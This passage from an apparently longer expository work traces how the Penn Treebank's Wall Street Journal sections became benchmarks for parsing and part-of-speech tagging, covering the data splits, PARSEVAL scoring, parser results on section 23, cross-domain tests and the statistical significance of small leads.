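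The split for tagging took longer to standardize. In 1996, Ratnaparkhi divided the text into three consecutive blocks of 40,000, 8,000 and 5,485 sentences but gave no section numbers. Collins, in *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models* (2002), used sections 00 to 18 for training, 19 to 21 for development and 22 to 24 for testing, and this became the standard.

Researchers used a third split for language modelling, the task of predicting the next word. This split became widely known around 2010 through work on neural networks by Tomáš Mikolov and others, who used a version of the text with a 10,000-word vocabulary.

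| Task | Training set | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 02–21 | usually 22, sometimes 00 or 24 | 23 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 00–18 | 19–21 | 22–24 |
| Language modelling | 00–20 | 21–22 | 23–24 |

All three splits keep sections whole, so no article is divided between training, development and test data. Section 23 is test data for all three tasks, but the splits conflict elsewhere. Section 22 is usually development data for parsing, and always for language modelling, but it is test data for tagging. A group that chooses between versions of a parser by their scores on section 22, and then reports the winner's tagging accuracy on sections 22 to 24, has used part of the tagging test set to make its choice. Sections 19 to 21 are development data for tagging, but a parser trained on the standard parsing training set has already learned from them, so its tagging score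 there would be too high. Section 24 is test data for tagging and language modelling, although some parsing researchers used it for development.

Chunking finds simple noun phrases without building a whole tree, and its data split also conflicts with the one for tagging. Collins used data that Lance Ramshaw and Mitchell Marcus had introduced in 1995, training his chunker on sections 15 to 18, developing it on section 21 and testing it on section 20. A chunker often takes its tags from a tagger, and if that tagger was tuned on sections 19 to 21, the development data for tagging, the chunker's test sentences have already influenced its tags. These overlaps do no harm when each system performs one task alone, but a group that combines systems has to check every split.

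### Later releases

After the first CD-ROM, users asked for more consistent annotation and for a record of who did what to whom in each sentence. The project responded with Treebank II, a new annotation style. In "The ball was thrown by Chris", for example, an invisible element after "thrown" points back to "The ball", and a label marks "Chris" as the logical subject, so a program can work out that Chris threw the ball. Taylor and her co-authors recall that the project again looked for a reliable way to separate arguments from adjuncts, but gave up as it had before. It settled for labelling a few clear roles, such as place, time and purpose. Annotators could also mark a phrase as "closely related" to the verb, but less experienced annotators used this label inconsistently.

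The richer annotation barely changed the parsing benchmark. Magerman used the second version of the treebank but ignored the invisible elements and the information about who did what. Most later researchers also removed them before scoring, so parsers were still tested on something close to the skeletal structure of the first phase.

The project ended in 1996. *Treebank-3*, released in 1999, combined a million words of the *Journal* in the new style with parsed text from the Brown Corpus and from recorded telephone conversations. In October 2016 its distributor, the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), added 252 missing *Journal* files, so two groups using *Treebank-3* could have different files.

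In 2000, the Linguistic Data Consortium also released *BLLIP 1987-89 WSJ Corpus Release 1*, which contained about 30 million words from three years of the *Wall Street Journal*. A team at Brown University had tagged and parsed the text automatically. The corpus gave parsing researchers far more text than the treebank, but the two overlapped, so anyone who used it as extra training data had to check that it did not include articles from their test set.

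A more thorough revision came out of OntoNotes, a later project that annotated text in several languages with sentence structure, word senses and coreference. OntoNotes updated 1,728 of the treebank's 2,312 parsed *Journal* files. The LDC then revised the whole set, with a gift from Google, and Bies, Mott and Warner (2015) published the result in *English News Text Treebank*. The revision changed the tags, the annotated sentence structure and the way the text was divided into words.

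These changes made the annotation more consistent, but scores on the revised text were no longer directly comparable with earlier results. A parser's score can change even if its output stays the same, because the correct answers have changed. A group that switched to the revision would have had to rerun older parsers for a fair comparison. Nine years after the revision appeared, *Automatic Prediction of the Performance of Every Parser* still used *Treebank-3*.

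### Who could take part

The LDC distributed the treebank to its members, and non-members could buy a licence. In 1993, researchers could also get a smaller part of the corpus on tape directly from the project, and a CD-ROM from the Association for Computational Linguistics held about 3 million tagged words but only a small sample of parsed text. A student who needed the full benchmark usually depended on a university or company that had paid for access. The licence prohibited passing the data on to others.

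For groups that could pay, the arrangement saved a lot of work. At 750 words an hour, correcting the structure of a million words takes more than 1,300 hours, not counting the time spent on tags, training annotators and writing guidelines. The data also spread quickly. In September 1993, Marcus told the project's funders at the US Air Force that about half the papers at that summer's workshop on large text corpora had used it.

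The licence restricted who could have the data, but every buyer received both the training and test sections, with the correct answers. The ATIS organisers had supplied new questions for each round of tests, whereas treebank users ran the test themselves. These users could score a parser on section 23 as often as they liked, and readers had to trust that they had not used those scores to improve the parser.

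## Parsing the Wall Street Journal: section 23 as a test set

By 1997, parsing researchers had a common test set, the 2,416 sentences of section 23. They also adapted a 1991 proposal into a common method for scoring trees that are only partly right.

### The PARSEVAL score

The proposal came from a group that included the developers of nine English grammars, who disagreed about even simple sentences. *A Procedure for Quantitatively Comparing the Syntactic Coverage of English Grammars* (Black, Abney and colleagues, 1991) gives the example "The famed Yankee Clipper, now retired, has been assisting as a batting coach". The only phrases that all nine grammars recognised in it were "as a batting coach" and "a batting coach". Some of the differences were matters of convention, such as whether to treat a comma as a separate unit.

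The group's procedure, known as PARSEVAL, removes many of these differences before the comparison. It deletes punctuation, auxiliary verbs and a few other items from both the parser's tree and the treebank's tree, and then any brackets that enclose only one word. It compares the remaining brackets but ignores their labels, since each grammar had its own. The group tested the procedure on 14 sentences, using the majority analysis as the reference. On average, the grammar writers' ideal analyses contained 94% of the reference brackets. The group considered this close enough to accept the Penn Treebank's trees as a common reference.

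Each pair of brackets marks a constituent, a group of words that forms a unit. Magerman built a parser that used the treebank's own labels, so he could apply a stricter rule, under which a constituent is correct only if it covers the right words and has the right label. This labelled version became the usual one:

precision = correct constituents / all constituents in the parser's tree

recall = correct constituents / all constituents in the reference tree

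F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Take the sentence "She saw the man with the telescope", and suppose that she was the one using the telescope. The reference tree and a parser's attempt might look like this:

```
Reference: (S (NP She) (VP saw (NP the man)
                               (PP with (NP the telescope))))

Parser:    (S (NP She) (VP saw (NP (NP the man)
                                   (PP with (NP the telescope)))))
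```

The reference has six constituents: the whole sentence, "She", "saw the man with the telescope", "the man", "with the telescope" and "the telescope". The parser finds all six but attaches "with the telescope" to "the man", which adds a seventh constituent, "the man with the telescope". Recall is 6/6, precision is 6/7, or 85.7%, and F1 is about 92.3%.

The parser has the wrong person holding the telescope and still scores above 92. It also scores a perfect zero on crossing brackets, another of the 1991 measures, which counts constituents that overlap a reference constituent without either containing the other. Manning and Carpenter (1997), in *Probabilistic Parsing Using Left Corner Language Models*, called the treebank "a fairly weak testbed" because its trees are so flat. If the reference had an extra bracket around "saw the man", the same parser would miss it, and its recall and F1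 would both fall to 85.7%.

Black and his co-authors averaged precision and recall over sentences. Later researchers usually added up the constituents in the whole test set before calculating either figure, which gives long sentences more weight.

### From 84 to 96

Magerman's parser, SPATTER, built a tree through a series of decisions, such as which tag to give a word or whether a phrase ends there. It used the treebank to estimate the probability of each option given the nearby words and phrases. Magerman first tested it on sentences from IBM computer manuals, for which IBM had spent ten years developing a grammar. SPATTER produced no crossing brackets in 76% of the sentences, compared with 69% for IBM's parser. He also tested it on section 00 of the *Wall Street Journal*, leaving out sentences of more than 40 words, and his precision and recall work out to an F1 of about 84. SPATTER also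 scored about 84 on section 23 in Collins's 1997 comparison.

*A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies* (Collins, 1996) presented a parser that matched or beat SPATTER with a much simpler method. It used the head, or main word, of each phrase to estimate the probability that one word depends on another. For the telescope sentence, such a parser would estimate whether "with" is more likely to depend on "saw" or on "man". Because both parsers ran on *Journal* text, the result showed that SPATTER's added complexity was unnecessary for this level of accuracy.

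Published scores from this period are hard to compare, partly because some researchers left out long sentences. Kummerfeld, Hall and colleagues (2012) solved this in *Parser Showdown at the Wall Street Corral* by running the public versions of the main parsers on every sentence of section 23. The table gives some of their results. An exact match is a sentence whose whole tree agrees with the reference.

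| Parser | Main idea | F1 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins, model 1 (1997) | Dependencies between head words | 87.1 | 30% |
| Collins, model 2 (1997) | Also tracks which arguments a word takes | 87.6 | 33% |
| Charniak (2000) | Richer context for each decision | 89.7 | 37% |
| Berkeley (2006–07) | Automatically subdivided labels | 90.1 | 37% |
| Charniak, self-trained (2006) | Learns from automatically parsed news | 91.0 | 41% |
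| Charniak, reranked (2005) | Second program chooses among candidate trees | 91.4 | 44% |
| Charniak, both (2006) | Self-training and reranking | 92.1 | 45% |

Collins's third model, which handled the treebank's invisible elements, scored only 0.04 points higher than the second. That small gain is weak evidence against handling them, because the scoring ignored those elements.

In *Statistical Parsing with a Context-free Grammar and Word Statistics* (1997), Eugene Charniak of Brown University presented a parser that outperformed earlier ones. It was similar enough to two of them that he could use the shared data to test which design differences most affected performance.

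The Berkeley parser was slightly more accurate than Charniak's 2000 parser without using any statistics on word pairs, challenging the assumption that a good parser needed them. It used a latent-variable grammar, in which the training program automatically divided the treebank's labels into useful finer types that no annotator had marked. For example, English noun phrases behave differently as subjects and objects ("she" and "her"), but the treebank's basic label for both is NP.

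Reranking gave a larger gain. The first parser produces a list of, say, 50 likely trees, and a second program chooses among them using features too complicated for the first search. This raised the score of Charniak's parser by 1.7 points without any outside data. With the self-trained parser, a perfect choice from each list of 50 would have scored 97.2, while the reranker scored 92.1. Extending the list to 1,000 trees did not improve the reranker's score.

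Self-training produced the first large gain in the table from outside text. Charniak and his colleagues ran the reranking parser on articles from the *Los Angeles Times* and added its output to the training set as if it were correct. This raised the basic parser's score by 1.3 points and the reranked parser's by 0.7. Part of the benefit came indirectly from the reranker, which had chosen the trees added to the training set.

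Neural networks made outside data even more important. In *Grammar as a Foreign Language* (2015), Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues trained a network to "translate" a sentence into a string of brackets. It scored 88.3 when trained on the treebank alone and 92.1 when also trained on millions of sentences that existing parsers had annotated. In *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder* (2018), Kitaev and Klein reached 93.55 with the treebank alone and 95.13 when they added word representations from a network pre-trained on a large body of unannotated text. By 2020, parsers that used larger pre-trained networks scored about 96.4.

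More than nine of the twelve points gained since SPATTER therefore came from better use of the same 40,000 training sentences. Most of the rest came with pre-training, so the latest scores partly measure how much text a network was trained on beforehand. The highest achievable score is probably below 100 because the treebank contains mistakes.

### The errors behind the score

Two parsers with the same F1 can make quite different mistakes, and a single mistake can affect one constituent or several. In the telescope example, a wrong attachment added one constituent. Kummerfeld and his co-authors give another example, "He was named chief executive officer of Applied in 1986", where a parser that attaches "in 1986" to "Applied" instead of to "named" produces four wrong constituents and misses three right ones. The second error therefore lowers the PARSEVAL score much more than the first, although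 each misplaces one prepositional phrase.

To count mistakes instead of brackets, they wrote a program that repairs a parser's tree step by step, by moving, adding or deleting parts, until it matches the reference as closely as possible. Each repair counts as one error, and the program classifies it by what it had to change. For Charniak's parser with self-training and reranking, some of the results on section 23 were:

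| Type of error | Errors | Wrong or missing constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Attaching a prepositional phrase | 846 | 1,455 |
| Phrase of a single word | 490 | 490 |
| Attaching a clause | 385 | 913 |
| Right words, wrong label | 377 | 754 |
| Joining phrases with "and" or similar words | 209 | 557 |

Errors in single-word phrases are the second most common of these errors, but they affect F1 much less than errors in clauses do. A developer who wanted a higher score would work on clauses first. Someone who used a parser to find out who did what might have different priorities, since many label errors leave the grouping of words intact.

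The analysis also showed which errors fifteen years of work had reduced least. Between Collins's parser and the best one in the study, every type of error became less common, but clause attachment errors fell by only 24% and label errors by 29%. Reranking reduced most types of error but had little effect on prepositional phrase attachment. The right attachment was often in the list of candidate trees, and Kummerfeld and his co-authors suggest that the reranker lacked the features to recognise it.

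### When a lead on section 23 is real

A lead of half a point could also result from which sentences happen to be in section 23. Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012) studied this in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, using the paired bootstrap. This method draws sentences at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and scores both parsers on the sample. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the gap between them varies. The result is a *p*-value, an estimate of how likely a gap at least as large as the observed one would be if neither parser were better. Researchers conventionally call a gap significant if *p* is below 0.05.

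Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues first checked whether the method works when the test sentences come from the text of interest. They treated the 24,000 parsed sentences of the Brown Corpus as if they were all of English, so they knew which parser in each pair was truly better. They then drew small test sets of 1,600 sentences. In 869 (92%) of the 942 comparisons where *p* was between 0.04 and 0.06, the parser that led on the small test set was also better on the full corpus.

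The next experiment took parsers that led on section 23 and checked whether they also led elsewhere. It grouped the pairs of parsers by their *p*-value on section 23. The percentages show how often the leader on section 23 also won on the other text:

| *p*-value on section 23 | Section 22 | Section 24 | Brown Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00125–0.0025 | 97% | 95% | 73% |
| 0.005–0.01 | 92% | 85% | 56% |
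| 0.02–0.04 | 87% | 78% | 51% |
| 0.04–0.08 | 83% | 74% | 48% |

A lead that just reached significance on section 23 usually held in other sections of the *Journal*, but it predicted the winner on the Brown Corpus no better than chance. Berg-Kirkpatrick and his co-authors concluded that *p* had to be below 0.00125 before a win on section 23 gave a reasonable indication of which parser would win on Brown. The significance test was not faulty, but it applies only to new sentences of the same kind, and Brown includes text unlike the *Journal*, such as mystery novels.

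O'Connor's lecture slides *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)* (2018), which discuss these results, list several other problems that such tests do not cover, including tuning on the test set and reusing it over many papers. Reuse was certainly a risk for section 23. Kummerfeld and his co-authors chose it for their error analysis because it was the only section they were sure nobody had used to develop any of the parsers. But researchers had been publishing scores on it for years, and those scores could have influenced which ideas other groups pursued.

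### Parsing the Brown Corpus

Gildea (2001), in *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance*, tested how a parser performs on text other than newspaper articles. He built an approximate copy of Collins's first model, trained it on *Journal* text, Brown text or both, and tested it on sentences of up to 40 words. The parsed part of the Brown Corpus is mostly fiction, with science fiction, romance and humour among its genres.

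| Training text | Test text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal* | *Journal* | 86.4 |
| *Journal* | Brown | 80.6 |
| Brown | Brown | 84.0 |
| *Journal* and Brown | Brown | 84.3 |

The *Journal* parser scored 5.8 points lower on Brown than on the *Journal*. Training on Brown instead recovered 3.4 of those points, even though the Brown training set had only about half as many sentences. *Journal* sentences were therefore a poor substitute for Brown sentences, and adding them to the Brown training set gained only 0.3 points. The other 2.4 points may have been lost because Brown is harder to parse or because its training set was too small. They are not evidence that the parser had specialised in the *Journal*, since a parser trained on Brown lost them too.

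Word pairs were an obvious possible cause of the loss, since a parser that has learned which nouns go with which verbs in financial news may have little use for that knowledge in a romance. Gildea removed all the word-pair statistics from his model and found that they had given no benefit on Brown. More surprisingly, removing them lowered the score on the *Journal* itself by only about half a point.

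Bikel's *A Distributional Analysis of a Lexicalized Statistical Parsing Model* (2004) explained why. The parser was using word-pair statistics, but they changed little because the probabilities were almost the same as those it would have estimated without knowing the head word. The usual explanation had been that the parser could rarely use these statistics, since most word pairs in a new sentence had never occurred in the training set. Bikel had found some support for this, as his version of Collins's second model could use them for only 1.49% of the probabilities it requested. However, most of those requests concerned trees that the parser later rejected. When he had it follow only the trees it finally chose, the figure rose to 28.8%.

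Parser developers had credited much of their success to these statistics. A higher score on section 23 showed that a parser was better overall, but not which part of it was responsible, so researchers had to take parsers apart to find out.

Later work on Brown was more encouraging. McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006), in *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation*, examined the worry that parsers with ever more features were becoming too finely tuned to the *Journal*. Charniak's parser scored 89.7 on the *Journal* test set and 82.9 on Brown. Adding their reranker raised the Brown score to 85.2, even though it had over a million features and was trained only on *Journal* text, which made it a good candidate for overfitting. Self-training on the *Los Angeles Times* raised the score to 87.8. A parser and reranker both trained on annotated Brown text scored 88.4, only 0.6 points more.

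Together, the two techniques removed about 28% of the errors on Brown and, by Kummerfeld's figures, about 23% on section 23, so they helped at least as much on fiction as on the newspaper for which researchers had developed them. They also raised the score on recorded telephone conversations from 74.0 to 77.0, which is still very low.

The Brown figures depend on the set-up. Kummerfeld and his co-authors ran a parser of the same kind on eight whole genres of the corpus and got scores between 83.6 and 85.9, all below 87.8. Humour was the hardest genre, partly because of colloquial uses of "and" such as "She was a living doll and no mistake".

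### Parsing the web

*Overview of the 2012 Shared Task on Parsing the Web* (Petrov and McDonald, 2012) describes a larger test with web text, organised by Google researchers. Professional annotators had parsed about 2,000 to 4,000 sentences from each of five sources: emails, weblogs, newsgroups, business reviews and the question site Yahoo! Answers. Eleven research sites submitted 20 systems, which could learn from 30,060 annotated *Journal* sentences and from unannotated web text, but not from annotated web text. The organisers provided annotated emails and weblogs for development and tested the systems on the other three sources. The goal was to build a single system that could parse every kind of text.

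The organisers also ran every system on section 23. This version used the revised OntoNotes annotation and had only 1,640 sentences, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The table shows F1 for the systems that produced phrase-structure trees. The baseline is the Berkeley parser, trained only on the *Journal*.

| System | Section 23 | Average on web text |
|---|---|---|
| DCU-Paris13-1 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
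| Alpage-1 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| Alpage-2 | 89.9 | 82.1 |
| Stanford | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| IMS | 89.4 | 79.7 |
| DCU-Paris13-2 | 88.4 | 81.6 |
| Baseline | 88.2 | 77.1 |
| Vanderbilt | 87.9 | 77.5 |
| OHSU | 83.5 | 74.8 |

Every system did much worse on web text. Web writers use slang, make spelling mistakes and ask more questions than *Journal* writers do. Kummerfeld and his co-authors found that web addresses and phone numbers, which do not occur in the treebank, caused many errors inside noun phrases. Even the winning system, which combined several latent-variable grammars, lost 7 points (Le Roux, Foster and colleagues, 2012, *DCU-Paris13 systems for the SANCL 2012 shared task*).

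The order of the systems changed much less. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. But DCU-Paris13-2 and the baseline were less than 0.2 points apart on section 23 and 4.5 points apart on web text. In a separate contest for dependency parsers, which link each word directly to its head instead of building phrases, the best system on web text ranked seventh on section 23.

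*Graphs for SANCL-2012 web parsing results* (2012), a blog post, plotted the scores of both kinds of parser and found the same general pattern. At equal accuracy on the *Journal*, the phrase-structure parsers were about 1.6 points better on the web. According to the post, faults in the program that converted their trees into dependencies for scoring may explain part of this gap. A reader commented that parsers that do well on one kind of text tend to do well on others, but that tuning a parser to the *Journal* will not necessarily improve it on other text. When a team adapted its parser to the web, its score on the *Journal* typically fell slightly.

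### Had the field learned to parse one newspaper?

Petrov and McDonald thought researchers relied far too much on section 23, which they described as obsolete after 20 years of intensive use. They accepted that parsers that did better on the *Journal* generally did better on web text too, but attributed this to the many entries that combined several parsers, a method that tends to help on any text. In their view, work on the *Journal* alone would never close the gap in accuracy between the two.

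A parser with an F1 above 90 on section 23 could score far lower on email, so the published scores gave users of parsers a badly inflated idea of what to expect. Most of this drop in accuracy is due to ordinary distribution shift, and it does not show that the progress on section 23 was illusory. Testing whether researchers had overfitted to section 23 would require new *Journal* articles from the same period, annotated in the same way. The Brown and web tests cannot isolate overfitting because they also change the type of text.

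Most of the progress on section 23 carried over to other kinds of text. Reranking and self-training were among the largest improvements before neural parsers, and both also worked on fiction and telephone conversations. The gains that did not carry over were mainly small, such as the half point gained from word pairs or the barely significant leads in Berg-Kirkpatrick's experiment. This is a problem for the field because many papers reported gains of about that size.

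Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*, trained parsers on one treebank, tested them on other kinds of text, and found that neural parsers transferred about as well as older ones. Pre-trained networks substantially improved the scores on every kind of text, but they removed no larger a proportion of errors on unfamiliar text than on the *Journal*, so the gap between the two remained.

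## Part-of-speech tagging and differences of a tenth of a point

Leads in part-of-speech tagging were often even smaller than in parsing. By the 2010s, a new tagger might beat an older one by a tenth of a percentage point on sections 22 to 24 of the *Wall Street Journal* text. The task is to tag each word in a sentence with its part of speech, and most of the difficulty comes from words that can take several tags. "Present" is a noun in "a birthday present", a verb in "to present a paper" and an adjective in "everyone present". The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of words whose tags match the treebank's.

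### Why 97% is less than it sounds

Many words, such as "organization", always have the same tag. A program that gives every word its most common tag, regardless of context, typically gets at least 85% to 90% of words right, according to Wahde, Suvanto and Della Vedova in *A Challenging Data Set for Evaluating Part-of-Speech Taggers*. This leaves roughly ten percentage points of accuracy for better taggers to gain.

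Accuracy per word also doesn't show how often a sentence contains a mistake. The standard test set has 129,654 words in 5,462 sentences, or about 24 words per sentence. If a tagger gets 97% of words right and its errors fall at random, it will tag a 24-word sentence without a mistake about 48% of the time (0.97²⁴). Real errors cluster in difficult sentences, so the true figure is a little higher. The widely used Stanford tagger gets 97.35% of words right but only 57.1% of whole sentences, so a parser that relied on its tags would start with at least one mistake in about 43% of sentences.

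Rare tags have little effect on accuracy because few words carry them. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) tested 48 language models on nine annotation tasks. They warn that accuracy alone may hide poor results on the categories a researcher needs. Their software also reports macro F1, which averages the F1 for each tag so that rare tags count as much as common ones.

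### Where the 97% limit came from

Researchers often treated 97% accuracy as the human limit and therefore regarded tagging as almost solved. The figure comes from the treebank project's estimate that about 3% of its tags were wrong. But the project's annotators worked quickly from incomplete guidelines, and the texts that two annotators corrected had far fewer errors, so people can tag more accurately than the estimate suggests.

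A tagger can score above 97% by reproducing the annotators' habits, including their mistakes, because the same annotators labeled the training and test sets.

In 2011 Christopher Manning, one of the Stanford tagger's developers, examined a sample of its remaining errors. In 15.5% of them the treebank's tag was wrong, and in another 28% the annotators had been inconsistent or the guidelines set no clear standard, so faults in the annotation accounted for over two-fifths of the supposed errors. In a further 12% the right tag was unclear, as in "she was surprised when she came home", where "surprised" could be a verb or an adjective. Manning thought the tagger could plausibly have got 16% right, while 19.5% required a deeper understanding of the sentence or its context. The rest involved words that never appeared in the training set, or never appeared there with the right tag.

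If these proportions hold for the whole test set, annotation faults lowered the Stanford tagger's accuracy by more than one percentage point, about ten times a typical lead. Manning expected little gain from better machine learning and more from better linguistic descriptions, though he doubted that a short list of tags could ever fit every word. The best tagger of 2018 made about 15% fewer errors than Stanford's, a modest improvement for seven years of work.

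### Six taggers on the standard split

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, asked whether the published ranking of taggers would hold if the data were divided differently. They chose nine taggers dating from 2000 to 2018, each reported as the best of its time. Three failed to compile or run properly. Gorman and Bedrick trained and tested the other six on the standard split. They also used OntoNotes, which contains much of the same newspaper text with new tags by a single experienced annotator. The table gives the percentage of words, unknown words (those not in the training set) and whole sentences that each tagger labelled correctly.

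| Tagger | Treebank: words | Treebank: unknown words | Treebank: sentences | OntoNotes: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TnT (2000) | 96.46 | 85.91 | 47.71 | 96.22 |
| Collins (2002) | 97.14 | 87.89 | 54.41 | 96.79 |
| LAPOS (2011) | 97.22 | 88.74 | 56.02 | 97.09 |
| Stanford (2011) | 97.35 | 90.60 | 57.10 | 97.14 |
| NLP4J (2016) | 97.42 | 91.48 | 57.56 | 97.42 |
| Flair (2018) | 97.74 | 92.87 | 61.11 | 97.90 |

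The taggers rank in the same order as in the published results on all three treebank measures. Gorman and Bedrick reproduced the published accuracies of TnT and LAPOS exactly and came close for the others. But they got 97.42 for NLP4J, whose developer had reported 97.64. That 0.22-point gap is larger than LAPOS's lead over Collins, Stanford's over LAPOS, or NLP4J's over Stanford.

### McNemar's test

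To find out whether such leads could be due to chance, Gorman and Bedrick used McNemar's test, which considers only the words that exactly one of the two taggers got right. It counts those that only the first tagger got right, *b*, and those that only the second got right, *c*. If neither tagger is really better, each of these words is like the toss of a fair coin, and *b* and *c* should be about equal. With many words, a good approximation of the *p*-value starts from

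*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a *p*-value below 0.05.

Stanford's lead over LAPOS is 0.13 points, or about 170 words. Suppose that only Stanford was right on 1,085 words and only LAPOS on 915, for a total of 2,000. Then *z* is 170 divided by √2,000, or about 3.8, and 2,000 tosses of a fair coin would split this unevenly only about once in 7,000 attempts. Even if the two taggers had no errors in common, the total would be about 7,000 words and the *p*-value about 0.04.

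This explains how a tenth of a point can be statistically significant. On the treebank's standard split, the difference between every pair of the six taggers was significant. On OntoNotes, every difference was significant except the one between LAPOS and Stanford (*p* = 0.14).

The test assumes that errors on different words are independent, but words in the same newspaper article are related. One article in the training set uses "asbestos" fifteen times. If an article like that were in the test set, a tagger that had trouble with the repeated word could make the same error fifteen times.

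### Twenty random splits

Gorman and Bedrick then shuffled the sentences and split them 80/10/10 into new training, development and test sets. They did this twenty times, retraining and testing all six taggers each time. Because each of the twenty tests could produce a false positive, they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This lowered the *p*-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025. The last two columns show on how many of the twenty random splits the newer tagger was significantly better.

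| Comparison | Lead on the treebank's standard split | Treebank | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins over TnT | 0.68 points | 20 | 20 |
| LAPOS over Collins | 0.08 points | 20 | 7 |
| Stanford over LAPOS | 0.13 points | 1 | 0 |
| NLP4J over Stanford | 0.07 points | 19 | 20 |
| Flair over NLP4J | 0.32 points | 20 | 20 |

Stanford's lead over LAPOS was the largest of the three leads below 0.2 points, but it was the only one that disappeared. A reader who had only the standard split would have wrongly trusted it more than NLP4J's smaller lead over Stanford.

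Gorman and Bedrick concluded that the improvement from LAPOS to Stanford was "overfit to the standard split". Their evidence for this on the treebank is weaker than it looks. The improvement was significant in only one of twenty splits, but the stricter threshold makes significance harder to reach, and Stanford was behind LAPOS in only two splits. It may well have a real advantage on this text that is smaller than 0.13 points. On OntoNotes, though, it was behind in fourteen splits, so any advantage seems to depend on whose tags count as correct. The other comparisons were mostly stable, which is evidence that twenty years of progress on the standard split was real.

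The six taggers also made different mistakes. A hypothetical tagger that was right whenever at least one of them was right would have scored about 98.9%, 1.16 points more than Flair. Gorman and Bedrick found that many of the sentences on which the taggers disagreed most were headlines, where capital letters make ordinary nouns look like names. In "Chicken Chains Ruffled By Loss of Customers", four of the six tagged "Ruffled" as a proper noun, and only Flair tagged the whole headline correctly. These errors are more informative to developers than the ranking because they reveal a weakness that could be fixed.

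### Random splits are also too optimistic

Scores were slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one. Gorman and Bedrick attributed this to shuffling individual sentences, which spreads an article across the training, development and test sets. A tagger can then learn "asbestos" from some sentences of an article and be tested on it in others. The standard split keeps each article in a single set.

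In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied that random splits do not solve the real problem, because users want a tagger to work on text that nobody has annotated yet. They trained one neural tagger and tested it in five ways. The first two tests used the standard split and random splits. The third put the longest tenth of the sentences in the test set. The fourth used an adversarial split, which aimed to make the test set as unlike the training set as possible. Finding the most extreme split would take too much computation, so they approximated it by picking a sentence at random and using its nearest neighbours as the test set. They measured nearness by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the amount of change needed to turn one distribution into another. The fifth test used a new sample of news from the Chinese agency Xinhua, taken from OntoNotes.

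Because some test sets are easier than others, Søgaard and colleagues reported error reduction instead of accuracy:

*r* = (*p*ₛ − *p*ᵦ) / (1 − *p*ᵦ),

where *p*ₛ is the tagger's accuracy and *p*ᵦ is the accuracy of random guessing. If guessing gets 10% of words right, for example, an accuracy of 96.5% gives an error reduction of about 0.961.

| Test | Error reduction |
|---|---|
| Standard split | 0.961 |
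| Random splits | 0.962 |
| Longest sentences | 0.960 |
| Adversarial splits | 0.944 |
| New sample | 0.927 |

Subtracting each figure from 1 gives the tagger's errors as a share of the errors from guessing. This share is 3.8% on the random splits and 7.3% on the new sample, nearly twice as much. Even the adversarial splits, at 5.6%, underestimated the share on the new sample.

Søgaard and colleagues found a case where the new sample changed the ranking of taggers as well as their scores. They removed the tagger's CRF layer, which chooses the tags of a sentence together instead of one by one. Without it, the score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on the random splits but rose significantly, from 0.927 to 0.930, on the new sample of Xinhua's text. A researcher who used only random splits, even twenty of them, would have found the CRF layer better each time and missed that it did not help on the new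 sample.

Søgaard and colleagues acknowledge an important weakness in the tagging result. Different annotators may have tagged the two collections differently, so some of the tagger's extra errors on Xinhua may only be differences of convention. It is also debatable whether Xinhua's news is the same kind of text as the *Wall Street Journal*. Søgaard and colleagues argued that it was close enough, because a simple program could tell the Xinhua sample from the treebank's development set only 69% of the time, and it could already tell the treebank's own development and test sets apart 64% of the time.

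Their case is stronger for six other tasks, where annotator differences could not explain the results. These included writing headlines, predicting emojis and detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Random splits overestimated performance on new text for all seven tasks, and adversarial splits did so for four. The adversarial estimates were closer on average, but one task, detecting swapped words, dominates that average. Its error reduction was 0.808 on random splits, 0.706 on adversarial splits and 0.450 on new text.

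*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion after testing programs that divide words into meaningful parts, such as "un-", "friend" and "-ly", in 19 languages. On randomly chosen new test samples, one type of model had an average F1 of 0.80, the same as on its random splits, and two others also matched their random-split scores to two decimal places. Adversarial splits gave scores that were much too low.

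The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of new data. A random split predicts performance on more data from the same source, and Søgaard and colleagues wanted to predict performance on a different source. An adversarial split is a stress test whose severity depends on how it is constructed. *Splytters* (2026) presents a software library with 31 ways of splitting data. In its example, which uses artificial points in two interlocking crescents, the same program scored 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five adversarial ones. None of those five scores predicts performance on any particular new text.

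### When two taggers are practically equal

A significance test cannot show that two taggers are equally good. A high *p*-value may mean that the taggers are equal or that the test set is too small to separate them. With a large enough test set, even a difference too small to matter in practice becomes statistically significant. Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, therefore calculated the probability of three outcomes for each pair of taggers: the first is better, the second is better, or they are practically equivalent.

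Szymański and Gorman cut each collection into ten parts and tested each tagger on every part in turn, then repeated this with twenty different shuffles. That gave 200 measurements per tagger on the treebank and another 200 on OntoNotes. From these they estimated the typical gap between two taggers and how much it varies between datasets. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for the gap, each with a probability. They drew 50,000 values from this range and counted how many made each of the three outcomes the most likely one on a new dataset.

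They treated two taggers as practically equivalent if their accuracies differed by less than about 0.2 points. By this standard, LAPOS and Stanford had an 82% probability of being equivalent, and Flair had an 80% probability of being better than NLP4J. From least to most accurate, the order was TnT, Collins, LAPOS and Stanford together, NLP4J, and Flair. On unknown words alone, however, Stanford had a 77% probability of being better than LAPOS, so a user whose text contains many unfamiliar words might prefer it.

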